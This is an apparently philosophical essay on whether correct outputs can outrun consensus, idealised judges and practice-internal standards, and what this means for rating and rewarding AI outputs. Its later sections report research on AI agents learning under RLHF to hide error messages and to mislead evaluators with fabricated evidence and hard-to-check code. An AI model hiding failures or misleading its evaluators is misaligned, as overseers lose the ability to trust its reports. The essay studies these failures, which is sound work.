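Hale and Wright prefer to build a notion of truth directly. They call a claim "superassertible" if someone could obtain a warrant for it that would survive any amount of further scrutiny and new information. Every present judge may reject such a claim because none has the warrant yet. Brandom suspects that this cannot work, since people who improve their information may also pick up false beliefs that undermine a good warrant, and excluding false beliefs would make the definition rely on truth itself. Hale and Wright reply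 that new beliefs need only be warranted, and that false ones become harder to warrant as information grows. This reply is reasonable but offers no guarantee. The proposal also has trouble with facts that have left no trace. Presumably some exact number of raindrops fell on Syracuse on the day Archimedes died, but nobody can now obtain a warrant for any figure.

Reichard raises a different objection to Brandom. Ben can treat Ana's belief as a mere belief while treating his own as the facts, and nothing in the scorekeeping forces him to apply the distinction to himself. Brandom replies that Ben can consider how Ana scores *him*. She can coherently think both that the lump is gold and that Ben believes it is not, so Ben can learn that his believing something is different from its being so. Reichard answers that Ben could understand all this and still judge everyone, including Ana, against his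 own beliefs.

Kiryushchenko (2016), in *The Social and the Real*, finds a similar tension in Brandom's view that people's attitudes create norms, yet the whole community can be wrong. John McDowell objects that answering to one another is not enough to explain how thought can be about the world. Brandom's later work describes a community that keeps correcting itself, but Kiryushchenko notes that Brandom still has to explain how new facts enter the community's practice.

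These criticisms damage Brandom's attempt to explain objectivity in social terms, but not his observation that "this is so" and "we all accept this" are different claims. Defenders of the community view have to explain that difference too. The observation concerns only what the claims mean, however, and does not tell us what makes either of them true.

### When findings conflict

John Haugeland's "Truth and Rule-Following", in *Having Thought* (1998), gives an account of how the world can show a community to be wrong. Henry Jackman sets it out, quoting at length, in *Conventionalism, Objectivity and Constitution*. Haugeland distinguishes mundane skills, which let people recognise and handle things such as a rook or a deer, from constitutive skills, which let them tell whether the standards for such things allow a given combination of findings.

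Suppose everyone looking across a field sees a deer, but when they walk closer, everyone sees a cow. The two findings conflict only if people also hold to the standard that deer do not turn into cows. If they do, they have to give up one of the findings, and everything else they learn (the animal moos, a farmer milks it, it was in the barn yesterday) fits with its being a cow. Haugeland says such findings "gang up" on the odd one out. The first finding was wrong, even though it was unanimous and people made it in what they considered the proper way.

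This helps explain why the morning's verdict about a cow should count for more than the previous night's, a question the community view left open. Only the morning's verdict fits with a great many other findings.

Haugeland thinks greetings and dance steps are different. If everyone in a community came to treat a nod as the proper greeting, it would be the proper greeting, and no further finding could show otherwise.

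A follower of Kusch could point out that people decide the matter in the field too, since somebody must choose which finding to drop. But their choice is limited, because they cannot keep the rule about deer along with both findings. If they drop the rule whenever it becomes inconvenient, they can no longer test anything.

Jackman's own objection concerns the constitutive standards. Haugeland allows people to revise them, but says that doing so changes the game. Suppose we discovered that all cats had always been remote-controlled robots. If being an animal is part of the standard for being a cat, there have never been any cats. It seems more natural to conclude that we were wrong about what cats are, as chemists were about atoms. Jackman also points out that if rationality is a constitutive standard for beliefs, nobody can have irrational beliefs, although almost everybody does. He concludes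 that the standards must be open to correction too. Haugeland has shown how a community can be wrong in its findings, but not how it can be wrong in the standards it uses to test them.

### Two hypotheses about running time

In October 2026, computer scientists learned that two assumptions underlying a large part of their field were false. Both concern how the time needed to solve a problem grows with the size of the input.

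The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three numbers in a list of $n$ numbers add up to zero. In the list −7, 2, 5, 11, the first three do. The textbook algorithm takes about $n^2$ steps. The all-pairs shortest paths problem (APSP) is to find the shortest distance between every two points in a network of $n$ points, given the lengths of the direct links. The classical algorithms take about $n^3$ steps. The hypotheses were that no algorithm can do substantially better, so 3SUM requires $n^{2-o(1)}$ time and APSP requires $n^{3-o(1)}$, where $o(1)$ is a quantity that shrinks to zero as $n$ grows. An algorithm that lowered either exponent by any fixed amount would refute the corresponding hypothesis.

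Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026), in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, give algorithms that take $O(n^{1.9992})$ time for 3SUM and $O(n^{2.9995})$ for APSP, when the numbers are integers no larger than a fixed power of $n$. These algorithms disprove the 3SUM and APSP hypotheses, which ruled out any fixed reduction in the exponents 2 and 3. The savings have no practical use yet. Even ignoring the enormous constant factors, the 3SUM algorithm saves less than 2% of the steps on a list of a billion numbers, and it would halve them only on a list of about $10^{376}$.

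Experts had good reasons to believe them. Decades of work had produced only speed-ups that grow more slowly than any power of $n$. Theorists had also proved many reductions, which turn a fast algorithm for one problem into a fast algorithm for another. Both 3SUM and APSP reduce to a problem about finding triangles in sparse networks, and many researchers considered that problem one of the most reliably hard in the field. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried approaches similar to the one that worked, without success.

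Claude, Anthropic's AI model, found the algorithm. An Anthropic employee had asked an internal version to check and improve some cryptographic constructions whose security depends on a related problem. In a session of 16 million output tokens with no human input, it instead produced an algorithm that undermines the assumed hardness of that problem. The key step multiplies two long, thin tables of numbers when only a few entries of the result are needed. It follows a recursive method that Don Coppersmith published in 1982, but skips every branch that doesn't contribute to those entries. Existing reductions then carry the saving over to 3SUM and APSP. Researchers had built those reductions mostly as evidence that problems were hard, but the same reductions let one new algorithm make many of them easier. Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened the result, and a model later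 verified the main theorems with a proof checker.

Suppose a developer had trained a model in the summer of 2026 on the question "Can 3SUM be solved in $O(n^{2-\varepsilon})$ time for some fixed $\varepsilon > 0$?" One reward function gives 1 for the answer that most experts believe, and another gives 1 for an answer with a valid proof.

| Output | Correct? | Reward by consensus | Reward for a valid proof |
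|---|---|---|---|
| "No." | No | 1 | 0 |
| "Yes.", with no argument | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| "Yes.", with the algorithm and a valid proof | Yes | 0 | 1 |

The consensus reward would have trained the model to give the wrong answer and given no reward to the proof that refuted it. The reward for proofs depends on more than whether the answer is true, since a lucky guess scores 0. Until the model happened to produce a proof, every attempt would have scored 0, so the policy gradient would have been zero.

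Few complexity theorists would rate a complete proof by its conclusion without reading it. But a rater who has ten minutes to assess a long argument has good reason to think it is probably wrong if the whole field disbelieves its conclusion. A reward model trained on past judgments has no examples in its training data of such a conclusion being accepted.

The case is also weaker evidence against the community view than it may look. Theorists believed the hypotheses but never thought anyone had proved them, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams say they "were made to be tested". Mathematicians have sometimes wrongly accepted an actual proof. Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-colour theorem stood for eleven years before Percy Heawood found the gap. Still, an algorithm's running time does not depend on when somebody discovers it. If 3SUM has an algorithm that takes $O(n^{1.9992})$ time, the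 hypothesis was false all the years that nearly every expert believed it.

### Verdicts and norms

A defender of the community view can reply that mathematicians' own norms of proof decided the matter, without any outside authority. The hypotheses were refuted because an argument met the standards that complexity theorists already applied to each other, and those who had believed the hypotheses could accept the refutation without changing what they count as a proof.

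The reply depends on a distinction between a practice's verdicts and its norms. A verdict is the answer practitioners give to a particular question at a particular time, such as "3SUM needs quadratic time". A norm is a standard they hold one another to when giving verdicts, such as the rule that each step of a proof must follow from earlier ones.

I think the reply is correct about what happened, but anyone who makes it gives up the claim that an output cannot be wrong once every competent judge has accepted it. They keep only the claim that an output is correct if it meets the practice's norms. The defender could try to take back the concession by adding, as Kusch does, that norms have no definite content until people apply them. On that view, the norms of proof did not count against the 3SUM hypothesis until mathematicians accepted the refutation. But those mathematicians do not seem to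 have extended their norms. They checked whether each step followed, and they could have found that one did not.

The remaining dispute is whether correctness can outrun the norms as well. In the late nineteenth century, Gottlob Frege built arithmetic on a principle which implied that every condition determines a collection. Bertrand Russell then considered the collection of all collections that are not members of themselves. That collection is a member of itself if and only if it is not, which is a contradiction, so logicians gave up the principle. This can be described as discovering that a norm was mistaken. But logicians found the mistake by applying another norm, the ban on contradictions, so someone who thinks correctness cannot outrun the norms can still say that the practice corrected itself.

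Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem of 1931 shows that any consistent formal system that contains enough arithmetic, and whose proofs a computer could check, can neither prove nor disprove some arithmetical sentence. If every arithmetical sentence is true or false, then some truths cannot be proved by the system's rules. But mathematicians can adopt new axioms, so the theorem does not show that a truth could lie beyond every norm they might come to accept. Realists say that the undecided sentence has a truth value whatever anyone accepts, while those who tie truth to proof deny this. Another proof is unlikely to settle the disagreement, because they disagree about what a proof is evidence of. Both sides could still agree to reward valid proofs.

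### From physical fact to ethics

The case for independence is strongest for physical facts. Whether antibiotics cure colds depends on viruses and drugs, and judges can at most discover the answer. Correctness about physical facts can also outrun norms of inquiry, because even the best methods anyone will ever have may leave some questions unanswered, such as how many raindrops fell on Syracuse. In mathematics, correctness clearly outruns verdicts, but whether it outruns norms of inquiry is disputed.

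The case is weakest for etiquette. Haugeland seems right that a whole society cannot be systematically mistaken about how to greet people, but Burge's argument still applies to what people say about their customs. Everyone in a town might sincerely agree that dinner guests should arrive on time, while they all arrive twenty minutes late, expect others to do the same, and resent anyone who comes early. Their stated rule would be wrong, but only because it misdescribes what they do.

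Taste leaves a little more room for shared error. A whole audience may fail to laugh at a good joke because the microphone was broken or nobody caught an allusion. But the evidence that the joke was funny is that people laugh when they hear and understand it, which fits the response-dependent account of being funny.

Ethics is the most disputed case. Many societies accepted slavery, and their most learned members defended it. Most people today think those societies were wrong, not that slavery was right at the time and became wrong later. If right and wrong were a matter of current consensus, the first person to condemn slavery in such a society would have been mistaken by definition, which is hard to believe. But opponents of slavery often appealed to norms its defenders already professed, such as the equality of souls before God. The example is therefore stronger evidence that moral verdicts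 can be wrong than that the norms behind them can be wrong.

A moral realist might extend Putnam's argument by treating "good" as the name of whatever property our moral judgments have been tracking. Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons tested this idea with a thought experiment called Moral Twin Earth. Suppose people there use "good" to praise actions and guide their choices, as we do, but their judgments track a different property. If "good" worked like "water", they and we would be talking about different things when they call an action good and we call it bad. Yet it seems we would be disagreeing. If so, "good" does not get its meaning the way "water" does, and the realist needs another argument to show that a whole community's moral norms could be wrong.

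## Two intermediate views: idealised judges and standards internal to a practice

Suppose someone is sure that slavery was wrong even in societies where everyone accepted it, but doubts that any moral fact could hold regardless of how anyone would respond to it. They need a standard that depends on people in some way but isn't settled by what any actual community accepts. Some philosophers look for one in the verdicts that judges would give after certain improvements, such as learning all the relevant facts. Others think that activities such as mathematics, chess and friendship have their own standards of excellence, which people come to understand by taking part.

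### Firth's observer and Fred's diamond

Roderick Firth proposed the best-known theory of idealised judges in 1952. Ben-Moshe, in *A Defense of Modest Ideal Observer Theory*, quotes Firth's pattern for defining an ethical term, which for "right" gives

$$x \text{ is right} \iff \text{any ideal observer would approve of } x$$

Firth's ideal observer knows every non-ethical fact, can picture them all vividly, has no personal stake or passion that favours one party, is consistent, and is otherwise a normal human being. This is a response-dependent account, with an ideal observer replacing people with normal eyesight. Firth left ethical facts out of the observer's knowledge to avoid circularity, since an observer who already knew which acts were right would only be repeating that knowledge. He admitted that any plausible description of the observer would be "a partial description of God". Ben-Moshe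 objects that this makes it unclear how we could find out what the observer thinks, or why we should care.

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, starts from actual people. In his example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Fred has decided on A, yet there is a clear sense in which he wants B, and Yudkowsky calls this his volition. Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) applies the idea to all of humanity, as a goal for a superintelligent AI:

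$$\text{the AI should pursue } x \iff \text{people's extrapolated wishes cohere in favour of } x$$

A person's extrapolated wishes are those they would have if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the person they wish they were, and had developed further alongside others. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve out of hatred, although he believes that hatred never justifies killing. If he would be horrified by the decision once his hatred faded, killing Steve is not one of his extrapolated wishes.

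In CEV, wishes cohere when many people hold them strongly and few strongly oppose them. A strong, clear preference of 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, confused preference of 60%, so CEV isn't a majority vote. It takes less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. If the extrapolation becomes too chaotic, the AI should call a programmer or shut itself down instead of guessing.

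Yudkowsky was choosing a task for a machine, not defining goodness. Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, states the corresponding philosophical view, which he calls "idealizing subjectivism". It holds that something is valuable relative to a person if and only if, *and because*, that person would value it after some idealising procedure. The "because" means that the person's response explains the value rather than the reverse, which is the view's answer to the Euthyphro question.

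### The watch and the ice cream

In "Why Idealize?" (2005), David Enoch asked why anyone who holds such a view would improve the judges. He compared them to a watch. If the time is independent of the watch, it makes sense to charge the battery, because a charged watch is more likely to be right. If the time were whatever the watch showed, no reading could be wrong and charging the battery would be pointless. So someone who prefers informed judges to ignorant ones seems to think there is already something for them to get right.

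CEV is open to the same objection. If people's own wishes determine what counts as becoming better, then the extrapolated version of someone who wished to be more ruthless would be more ruthless. If something else determines it, then CEV is not founded on people's wishes.

Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, replies that we can specify the improvements as a procedure that isn't designed to reach a particular answer. To find out which ice cream a person likes best, testers can have her cleanse her palate between flavours, make sure she is equally hungry each time, and vary the order so that the taste of toothpaste doesn't always spoil the same flavour. They can do this double-blind, with no idea which flavour ought to win. Each step gives her a more accurate impression of what eating the ice cream is like.

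Sobel thinks philosophers idealise desires for the same reason. A woman may long to marry her high-school sweetheart without knowing that they are incompatible. If she would lose the desire once she understood what the marriage would be like, she wants the marriage she imagines, not the one she would get. Sobel adds that anyone who wanted to rig the result would be unlikely to choose a judge whose verdicts are so hard to know. He had himself pointed out a limit to such accurate forecasts. Nobody can compare all their possible first kisses, because only one kiss can be their first. Enoch was not persuaded and replied in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

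Sobel defends the procedure only for questions about what is good for a person, and it works less well elsewhere. A judge given all the facts about colds will know that antibiotics do nothing to viruses, so she will endorse the correct answer because it is already correct. The same is true of a judge who can see whether each step of a proof follows. Idealised endorsement can *make* an output correct only if all the other facts leave the question open, as they seem to with ice cream and may with ethics.

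For ethics, Ben-Moshe tries to derive the improvements from ordinary experience, drawing on the imagined "impartial spectator" in Adam Smith's *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759). A child whose mother praises him for a drawing his brother made may enjoy the praise at first, but will probably come to find it unsatisfying because she has the facts wrong. Later he may discount her praise even for his own drawings, because she is his mother, and look for a judge with no stake in the matter. People who continue in this way arrive at the idea of a spectator who knows the facts and favours nobody, without needing a list of right answers. Our first assessments of conduct are approval and disapproval, so Ben-Moshe thinks it reasonable to conclude that the improved spectator's approval constitutes what is right.

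Enoch explains the same behaviour differently. He thinks people correct for ignorance and bias because they believe there is something to get right. Ben-Moshe does not claim to rule this out. Enoch concedes that his objection does not apply to a philosopher who openly proposes to revise our ordinary idea of value instead of describing it.

A spectator formed in a slaveholding society might also be impartial only among slaveholders. Ben-Moshe therefore adds a universal spectator, who considers everyone an action affects. This gives the right verdict on slavery, but the decision to count everyone already looks like a moral judgment, and it is the one slaveholders would have disputed.

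Giving an idealised judge full information can cause problems. Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or errors of logic but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist learns that it would do the same to her. On the idealised-judge view, whether egoism is right for her may depend on whether her idealised self has read the book. She could discount any influence that would have worked whatever its content, but the novel may work because of its content. This test would also discount people's attachment to their home towns, since the same process would have attached them to other towns, and few of us regard that as brainwashing. Carlsmith also imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who prefers an incomprehensible pattern of reflected light to a world of happy puppies, and he can't tell whether this being has seen something important or gone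 mad.

Describing the procedure more exactly does not remove this difficulty. Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* defines the utility of a possible world as how good a person would judge it to be after an idealised process of reflection. Christiano (2012) tried to specify a goal of this general kind precisely in *A formalization of indirect normativity*. Definitions like these state an idealisation without first listing the right answers, but they don't explain why we should trust one procedure over another. Carlsmith concludes that people have to choose which of their hypothetical selves to treat as authoritative. If he is right, two people could choose different procedures without either being mistaken, and the standard would lose much of the independence that made ideal judges attractive.

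### Ratings as evidence of ideal verdicts

Nobody can hire Firth's observer to label outputs. Developers who accept the idealised view have only actual ratings to work with, and they can treat these as evidence of what better judges would say. If $V$ is the raters' verdict and $V^*$ is the verdict that ideal judges would give, the strength of the evidence from one approval depends on the ratio

$$\frac{P(V \text{ approves} \mid V^* \text{ approves})}{P(V \text{ approves} \mid V^* \text{ rejects})}$$

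Suppose raters approve 80% of the outputs that ideal judges would endorse and 20% of the others. An approval then quadruples the odds that ideal judges would endorse the output. If raters approve 80% of both groups, perhaps because all the outputs are well written, an approval leaves those odds unchanged.

Nobody can measure the ratio directly, because that would require ideal verdicts. But developers can give raters a little more time or information and see whether they change their minds, as the evaluators of the robot hand could once the scene let them judge depth. Yudkowsky's notion of "distance" suggests how far this can go. An extrapolated wish is at a short distance if the person would readily agree with it once someone explained it, at a medium distance if they would first need long education and argument, and at a long distance if they would find it incomprehensible. A rater might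 confirm a short-distance correction in an afternoon, but no one can confirm a long-distance one by asking, so today's ratings are very poor evidence of what Carlsmith's galaxy-sized self would prefer.

Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, observe that the standard way to make a reinforcement-learning agent moral is to let people train it or give feedback on its behaviour, without asking whether the information they provide is suitable. If correctness is whatever practitioners agree on, suitability depends on little more than whether these people are practitioners. On the idealised view, the question of suitability is central, because one competent rater's feedback may be much better evidence than another's of what an informed and impartial judge would say.

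### Chess for candy

In *After Virtue* (1981), Alasdair MacIntyre looks for the standard in the activity itself. He imagines an adult offering a clever seven-year-old who has no wish to play chess 50 cents' worth of candy to play once a week, and another 50 cents' worth for winning. As long as candy is the only reason to play, the child has every reason to cheat if he can get away with it. But he may in time enjoy the analytical skill, strategic imagination and competition that chess offers. If he cheats then, he defeats himself rather than his opponent.

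For MacIntyre, candy, money and fame are goods *external* to chess, because people can get them in other ways. The goods *internal* to chess are available only through chess or games very like it, and only people with experience of such games can recognise them. A practice, in his sense, is a complex cooperative activity with internal goods, which people achieve by trying to meet the standards of excellence that partly define the activity. Chess, farming and architecture are practices, but bricklaying and noughts and crosses are not. A newcomer has to accept that the standards have authority and that his own performance and taste fall short of them. Practitioners still criticise and revise the standards over a practice's history.

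Reward in training resembles the candy because it reinforces a win however the policy obtained it. Knoks and Slavkovik describe a related difference between an action and a fitting response. If two people give the same amount to Doctors Without Borders, one because people are dying and the other to look good, only the first gets things right. A reward computed from the donation alone would be the same for both.

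MacIntyre's account explains how a beginner can be wrong about chess or architecture, but it is less clear how all the experienced practitioners could be wrong. If only they can recognise the internal goods, an outsider cannot tell a practice with a real standard from one whose members merely admire each other.

### Good mathematics and more good mathematics

In *After Orthogonality* (The Gradient, 2026), Peli Grietzer builds on MacIntyre's idea of a practice and sums up how people act within one as "promote x x-ingly". For example, a mathematician advances mathematics by doing good mathematics, and friends deepen a friendship by being good friends. Grietzer contrasts this with scientists so devoted to spreading what they see as the truth that they resort to fraud, bribery and slander. He argues that people can cooperate in science because they mostly try to influence its future by doing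 good science.

His main example comes from the mathematician Terence Tao, whose essay "What is good mathematics?" lists many qualities that mathematicians value, such as elegant proofs, strong theorems and clear exposition. A piece of work may have only some of these, but Tao observes that mathematics that is good in one sense tends to lead to mathematics that is good in others, and he tentatively conjectures that a single notion of quality lies behind them all. Tao also holds that the best work is part of a larger story. Tao's example is Szemerédi's theorem of 1975, which states that any set containing a positive fraction of the whole numbers includes evenly spaced runs of every length. Hillel Furstenberg gave a new proof in 1977 using tools from the study of dynamical systems, and in 2004 Ben Green and Tao used the theorem to show that the prime numbers contain such runs too.

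Grietzer turns this into a requirement that he calls "material efficacy". There must be some property for which the mathematical actions that have the most of it are also roughly the best at producing more of it in future. The match is only rough. For example, if a billionaire promised 100 billion dollars to mathematical research on condition that the eminent mathematician Jacob Lurie did some long division by hand, doing it would help mathematics more than proving a theorem would.

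Grietzer takes the causal links that Tao describes as evidence that "good mathematics" refers to something real, though he grants that they do not define it. A healthy tiger tends to be a healthy tiger five minutes later, but a healthy human also tends to stay a healthy human, so there must be more to being a healthy tiger than a tendency to stay that way. One could instead conclude from Tao's observation that a mathematician's sense that a result is "on to something" matters only as a useful forecast of elegant proofs and strong theorems to come. Grietzer thinks that people do not usually reason about value in this way. They defend quantum physics by pointing to the technology it made possible, but they don't mean that it matters only for the technology.

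### A reward for promoting honesty honestly

Grietzer extends the idea to virtues such as honesty and kindness, and proposes a decision rule with two bounded terms. He gives it in words. In symbols it is

$$U(a) = f\big(x(a)\big) + g\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[\textstyle\sum_t x(a_t) \mid a\big]\Big)$$

where $x(a)$ is a rating of how honest the action $a$ is, and the sum runs over the agent's later actions $a_t$. Both $f$ and $g$ have a ceiling, and the ceiling on $g$ is lower. Suppose $f$ runs from 0 to 10 and $g$ from 0 to 3, and an agent has three options (the figures are invented):

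| Action | $f$ (honesty now) | $g$ (honesty later) | $U$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give a frank report | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Give a slightly less frank report and set up open records | 8 | 2.5 | 10.5 |
| Lie to gain control, then enforce honesty for decades | 2 | 3 | 5 |

The agent gives up a little frankness for the open records. It will not tell the lie, however much honesty the lie would secure, because the second term can offset a loss of at most 3 in the first. Without the ceiling on $g$, enough future honesty would justify any lie.

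The result depends on $x$. In training, a reward model (probably a language model) would supply the rating, and Grietzer's appendix gives four conditions for this to work:

1. The quality is natural enough that rewarding some instances of it makes the policy show it in new situations.
2. If acting well takes resources, acting well can usually build them. Someone who dreams of great acting could become President of the United States first and use the fame, but starting in a regional theatre and impressing better and better directors must work about as well.
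3. The policy can keep improving in the quality and in any ability it needs, without trading one for the other. A kind engineering manager, for example, can become more effective without becoming less kind.
4. The trained policy can serve as the basis for a new reward model that human experts judge to capture the quality better, and developers can repeat the process.

A bad quality such as flattery could meet the first three conditions. Flattery probably generalises well. It wins friends and influence, which provide more opportunities to flatter, and a system can become more capable while remaining just as flattering. Grietzer notes that some forms of "anti-excellence" promote themselves. Only the fourth condition could exclude flattery, but it relies on the approval of experts, and flatterers are best at winning approval.

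In practice, then, the proposal does return to endorsement. The experts may still be trying to apply a concept of honesty they could get wrong, as Hart's scorer can misapply the scoring rule. But in that case something other than their approval must make one reward model better than another. Grietzer answers that the norms that develop as members of a practice sincerely try to do excellent work partly define its ultimate norms. Today's mathematicians could all be wrong by the norms their successors will reach. But to the extent that this development defines the standard, members who sincerely developed their practice in a bad direction would not be making a mistake.

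Experts also have to decide what belongs to the practice. Grietzer asks whether an AI mathematician is doing mathematics when it opens a programming console, searches for new papers or harvests the Earth for computing power. He considers such questions hard but meaningful. All three might lead to more mathematics, so experts can't use the results to decide which ones count as mathematical.

A commenter on Grietzer's Substack post objects that he warns against imposing outside criteria on a practice but then imposes human virtues on machines, which may have excellences of their own or none beyond optimisation. This is a serious worry about what would be good for a machine, but it matters less for judging a machine's outputs, since a proof is a contribution to mathematics whoever or whatever wrote it.

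### Kempe's fertile mistake

The tendency of good work to produce more good work is evidence independent of raters only if we judge the later work by something other than raters' approval. Astrology produced charts, treatises and schools for two thousand years, and astrologers thought highly of many of them. If practitioners' approval is the only measure at every stage, a long line of approved work shows little more than that the practice can sustain itself.

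The evidence is better when later work passes tests that don't depend on admiration for the earlier work. Green and Tao's proof about the primes is valid or invalid whatever people think of Szemerédi's theorem, and the reductions that carried a faster algorithm over to 3SUM worked regardless of what anyone had thought of them. Results from separate areas that support one another like this resemble the findings that Haugeland said "gang up", and a shared taste among mathematicians doesn't explain them.

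Even so, an argument can be fertile without being correct. Kempe's 1879 argument for the four-colour theorem was wrong, but Heawood adapted its method in 1890 to prove that five colours are always enough, and Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken built on it in 1976 for the first successful proof that four are. A reward for later influence would have given Kempe's invalid proof a high reward, some of it nearly a century late. Influence can help to show which valid results are important, but someone still has to check that they are valid.

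### Flourishing as a discoverable standard

A practice can meet its own standards and still be bad for people. Philosophers in the natural law tradition, which goes back to Thomas Aquinas, judge this by human flourishing, and hold that we can discover what flourishing requires by studying human nature. A heart that does not pump blood is defective whatever anyone prefers. In the same way, health, friendship, meaningful work and some control over one's own life are good for people because of what human beings are. Everyone could be wrong about what helps them flourish, as everyone can be wrong about physics. An AI system should therefore be guided by what is good for people rather than by what they happen to want.

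Critics answer that living things rarely have such tidy functions. Leg muscles help circulate the blood, bones produce blood cells as well as holding up the body, and people eat for company as well as nourishment. They add that a society would be poorer if every mind worked the same way. Defenders of natural law reply that something with several functions still has functions, and that human nature allows for many temperaments and abilities. Critics also doubt that science could supply a set of values for an AI to pursue. Defenders say they want the system to understand what is good for people and act accordingly, rather than maximise a ranked list of goods.

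The defenders are right that people can discover facts about their own good. Medicine has shown that smoking harms people who enjoy it and want to continue. Cases where goods conflict are harder. A woman whose job gives her life meaning but is ruining her health may ask a model whether she should leave. Biology and psychology can describe what she would lose either way, but whether they can show which loss is worse is much less clear. If developers train the model on her question, they still have to score both the reply that tells her to stay and the reply that tells her to go.

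## Raters as fallible evidence of a standard

Suppose one of the two replies to the woman with the unhealthy job really is better. Raters may still choose the other because they are in a hurry, know too little about her, or share a prejudice about work. We can treat their rating as a fallible measurement of $S$, like a thermometer reading of temperature. Developers should then improve ratings as they would improve any instrument. Anyone who thinks a verdict can fail to match its standard can accept this position, whether the standard is a physical fact, a norm of some practice or the judgment of an ideal observer.

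### Five raters and a hidden gap

If $S$ is the true score of an output, we can write the score that rater $i$ gives it as

$$V_i = S + b + e_i$$

where $e_i$ is that rater's own slip and $b$ is an error that all the raters share. Averaging $n$ raters whose slips are independent divides the variance of the slips by $n$, but it leaves $b$ exactly as it was.

For yes-or-no verdicts, the classic result is the jury theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose five raters judge whether a proof is valid. Each is right 70% of the time, and one rater's mistakes have no connection with another's. The majority is right if at least three of them are:

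$$\sum_{k=3}^{5} \binom{5}{k}\, 0.7^k\, 0.3^{5-k} = 0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168 \approx 0.84$$

With 25 such raters, the majority would be right about 98% of the time.

Now suppose that three quarters of the proofs are easy, and each rater is right about 90% of those. The other quarter are invalid proofs with a well-hidden gap, and each rater is right about only 10% of them. Each rater is still right 70% of the time overall, but a majority of five is now right only about 75% of the time, and adding more raters cannot raise that figure above 75%. On the proofs with hidden gaps, a majority of five is right less than 1% of the time, which is worse than a single rater. The ratings don't reveal this, because the raters agree about the flawed proofs as often as about the easy ones. Developers can discover the error only by testing raters on proofs whose validity has been established in some other way.

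Rewarding approval makes matters worse, because training changes which outputs the raters see. In the example, raters approve a proof with a hidden gap 90% of the time, as often as they approve an easy valid proof. If proofs with hidden gaps are easier to produce than valid ones, the policy will produce more of them, and the raters' accuracy will fall even though the raters have not changed.

Yudkowsky has argued that raters' errors are regular and predictable, so a system that learned perfectly what raters reward would learn the errors too. In *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, an online dialogue about this claim, one participant asks why a slightly wrong reward would be catastrophic. The other replies that an approximate reward is fine if it is approximately right everywhere, but that human ratings are wildly wrong about some kinds of outcomes.

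### The error message that nobody sees

Raters often share an error because they all see the same incomplete record. Lang, Foote and colleagues analysed this case mathematically in *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024). In their main example, an AI agent installs software and a human evaluator reads only the log. The agent installs graphics drivers, which adds 1 point, and may then try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running computations on graphics cards. Success adds 10 points and failure subtracts 5. The agent can also suppress error messages, but hiding a failure subtracts another point because people dislike having information withheld from them.

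Suppose the CUDA installation works half the time. If it fails and the agent has suppressed the errors, the log looks the same as if the agent had stopped after installing the drivers. An evaluator who sees this log considers both explanations equally likely.

| What the agent does | True average value | Value as the evaluator sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Stops after the drivers | 1 | −2 |
| Tries CUDA and logs any errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
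| Tries CUDA and hides any errors | 3 | 4.5 |

In the last row, a successful installation is worth 11 points in total and a hidden failure is worth −5, so the true average is 3. But an evaluator who sees the silent log averages −5 (a hidden failure) with 1 (the agent stopped early) and gets −2. The apparent average is therefore (11 − 2)/2 = 4.5, and RLHF trains the agent to hide its errors. The evaluator would have to be more than 83% sure that a silent log conceals a failure for honest logging to score higher. A hundred evaluators with the same log and the same beliefs would make the same mistake.

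Lang and colleagues prove a general result for cases in which events fully determine what the evaluator observes. Given unlimited comparisons, RLHF selects the policy with the highest apparent value. If that policy is not truly the best, and the best policy does not look best, the selected policy must show at least one of two faults. In *deceptive inflation*, it looks better than the best policy, partly because evaluators overestimate it more. In *overjustification*, evaluators underestimate it less than they underestimate the best policy, but it achieves less. Lang and colleagues compare overjustification to a doctoral student who has one hour a week with an adviser and spends all of it describing last week's work, leaving no time to plan the next step.

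Developers could try to allow for what the evaluator can't see. Lang and colleagues tested this with simulated evaluators whose beliefs they knew exactly. In four small problems where standard RLHF chose the wrong policy, allowing for the evaluator's beliefs led to the best policy in three, though they attributed one of those successes to luck. It failed in the fourth, which is the case in the table. When CUDA installs successfully, the log is the same whether or not the agent was suppressing errors, so the evaluator's choices can reveal only an average of the values they place on those two outcomes. Many different reward functions fit those choices, including some that strongly favour hiding errors. A fuller log could narrow them down, which more data of the same kind can't do.

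### Hurried evaluators in 2024

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, looked for this kind of effect in people. They chose tasks with known answers so they could grade the evaluators as well as the models. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it and write their own tests. The evaluators earned more for correct verdicts and did not know whether an output came from a model before or after RLHF.

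| Task and source of the reward | Evaluators' error rate, before → after RLHF | Wrong outputs they accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading; reward model trained on judgments made without a time limit | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading; reward model trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two models' replies | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming; reward for passing two simple tests, to imitate how people check programs | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

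Approval rose by between 6 and 14 percentage points, while correctness barely improved. In the first row, evaluators ended up less accurate than a coin toss. By Condorcet's formula, if five independent evaluators had each had a 41.5% chance of being right on every question, their majority would have been right only 34% of the time.

After RLHF, the reading model produced more convincing fabricated evidence and more consistent arguments for wrong answers. The programming model produced code that was harder to read, and some of its wrong programs passed every test the evaluators wrote. When Wen and colleagues rewarded models for correctness itself, wrong outputs misled people far less often, which suggests that the problem was the reward rather than reinforcement learning itself.

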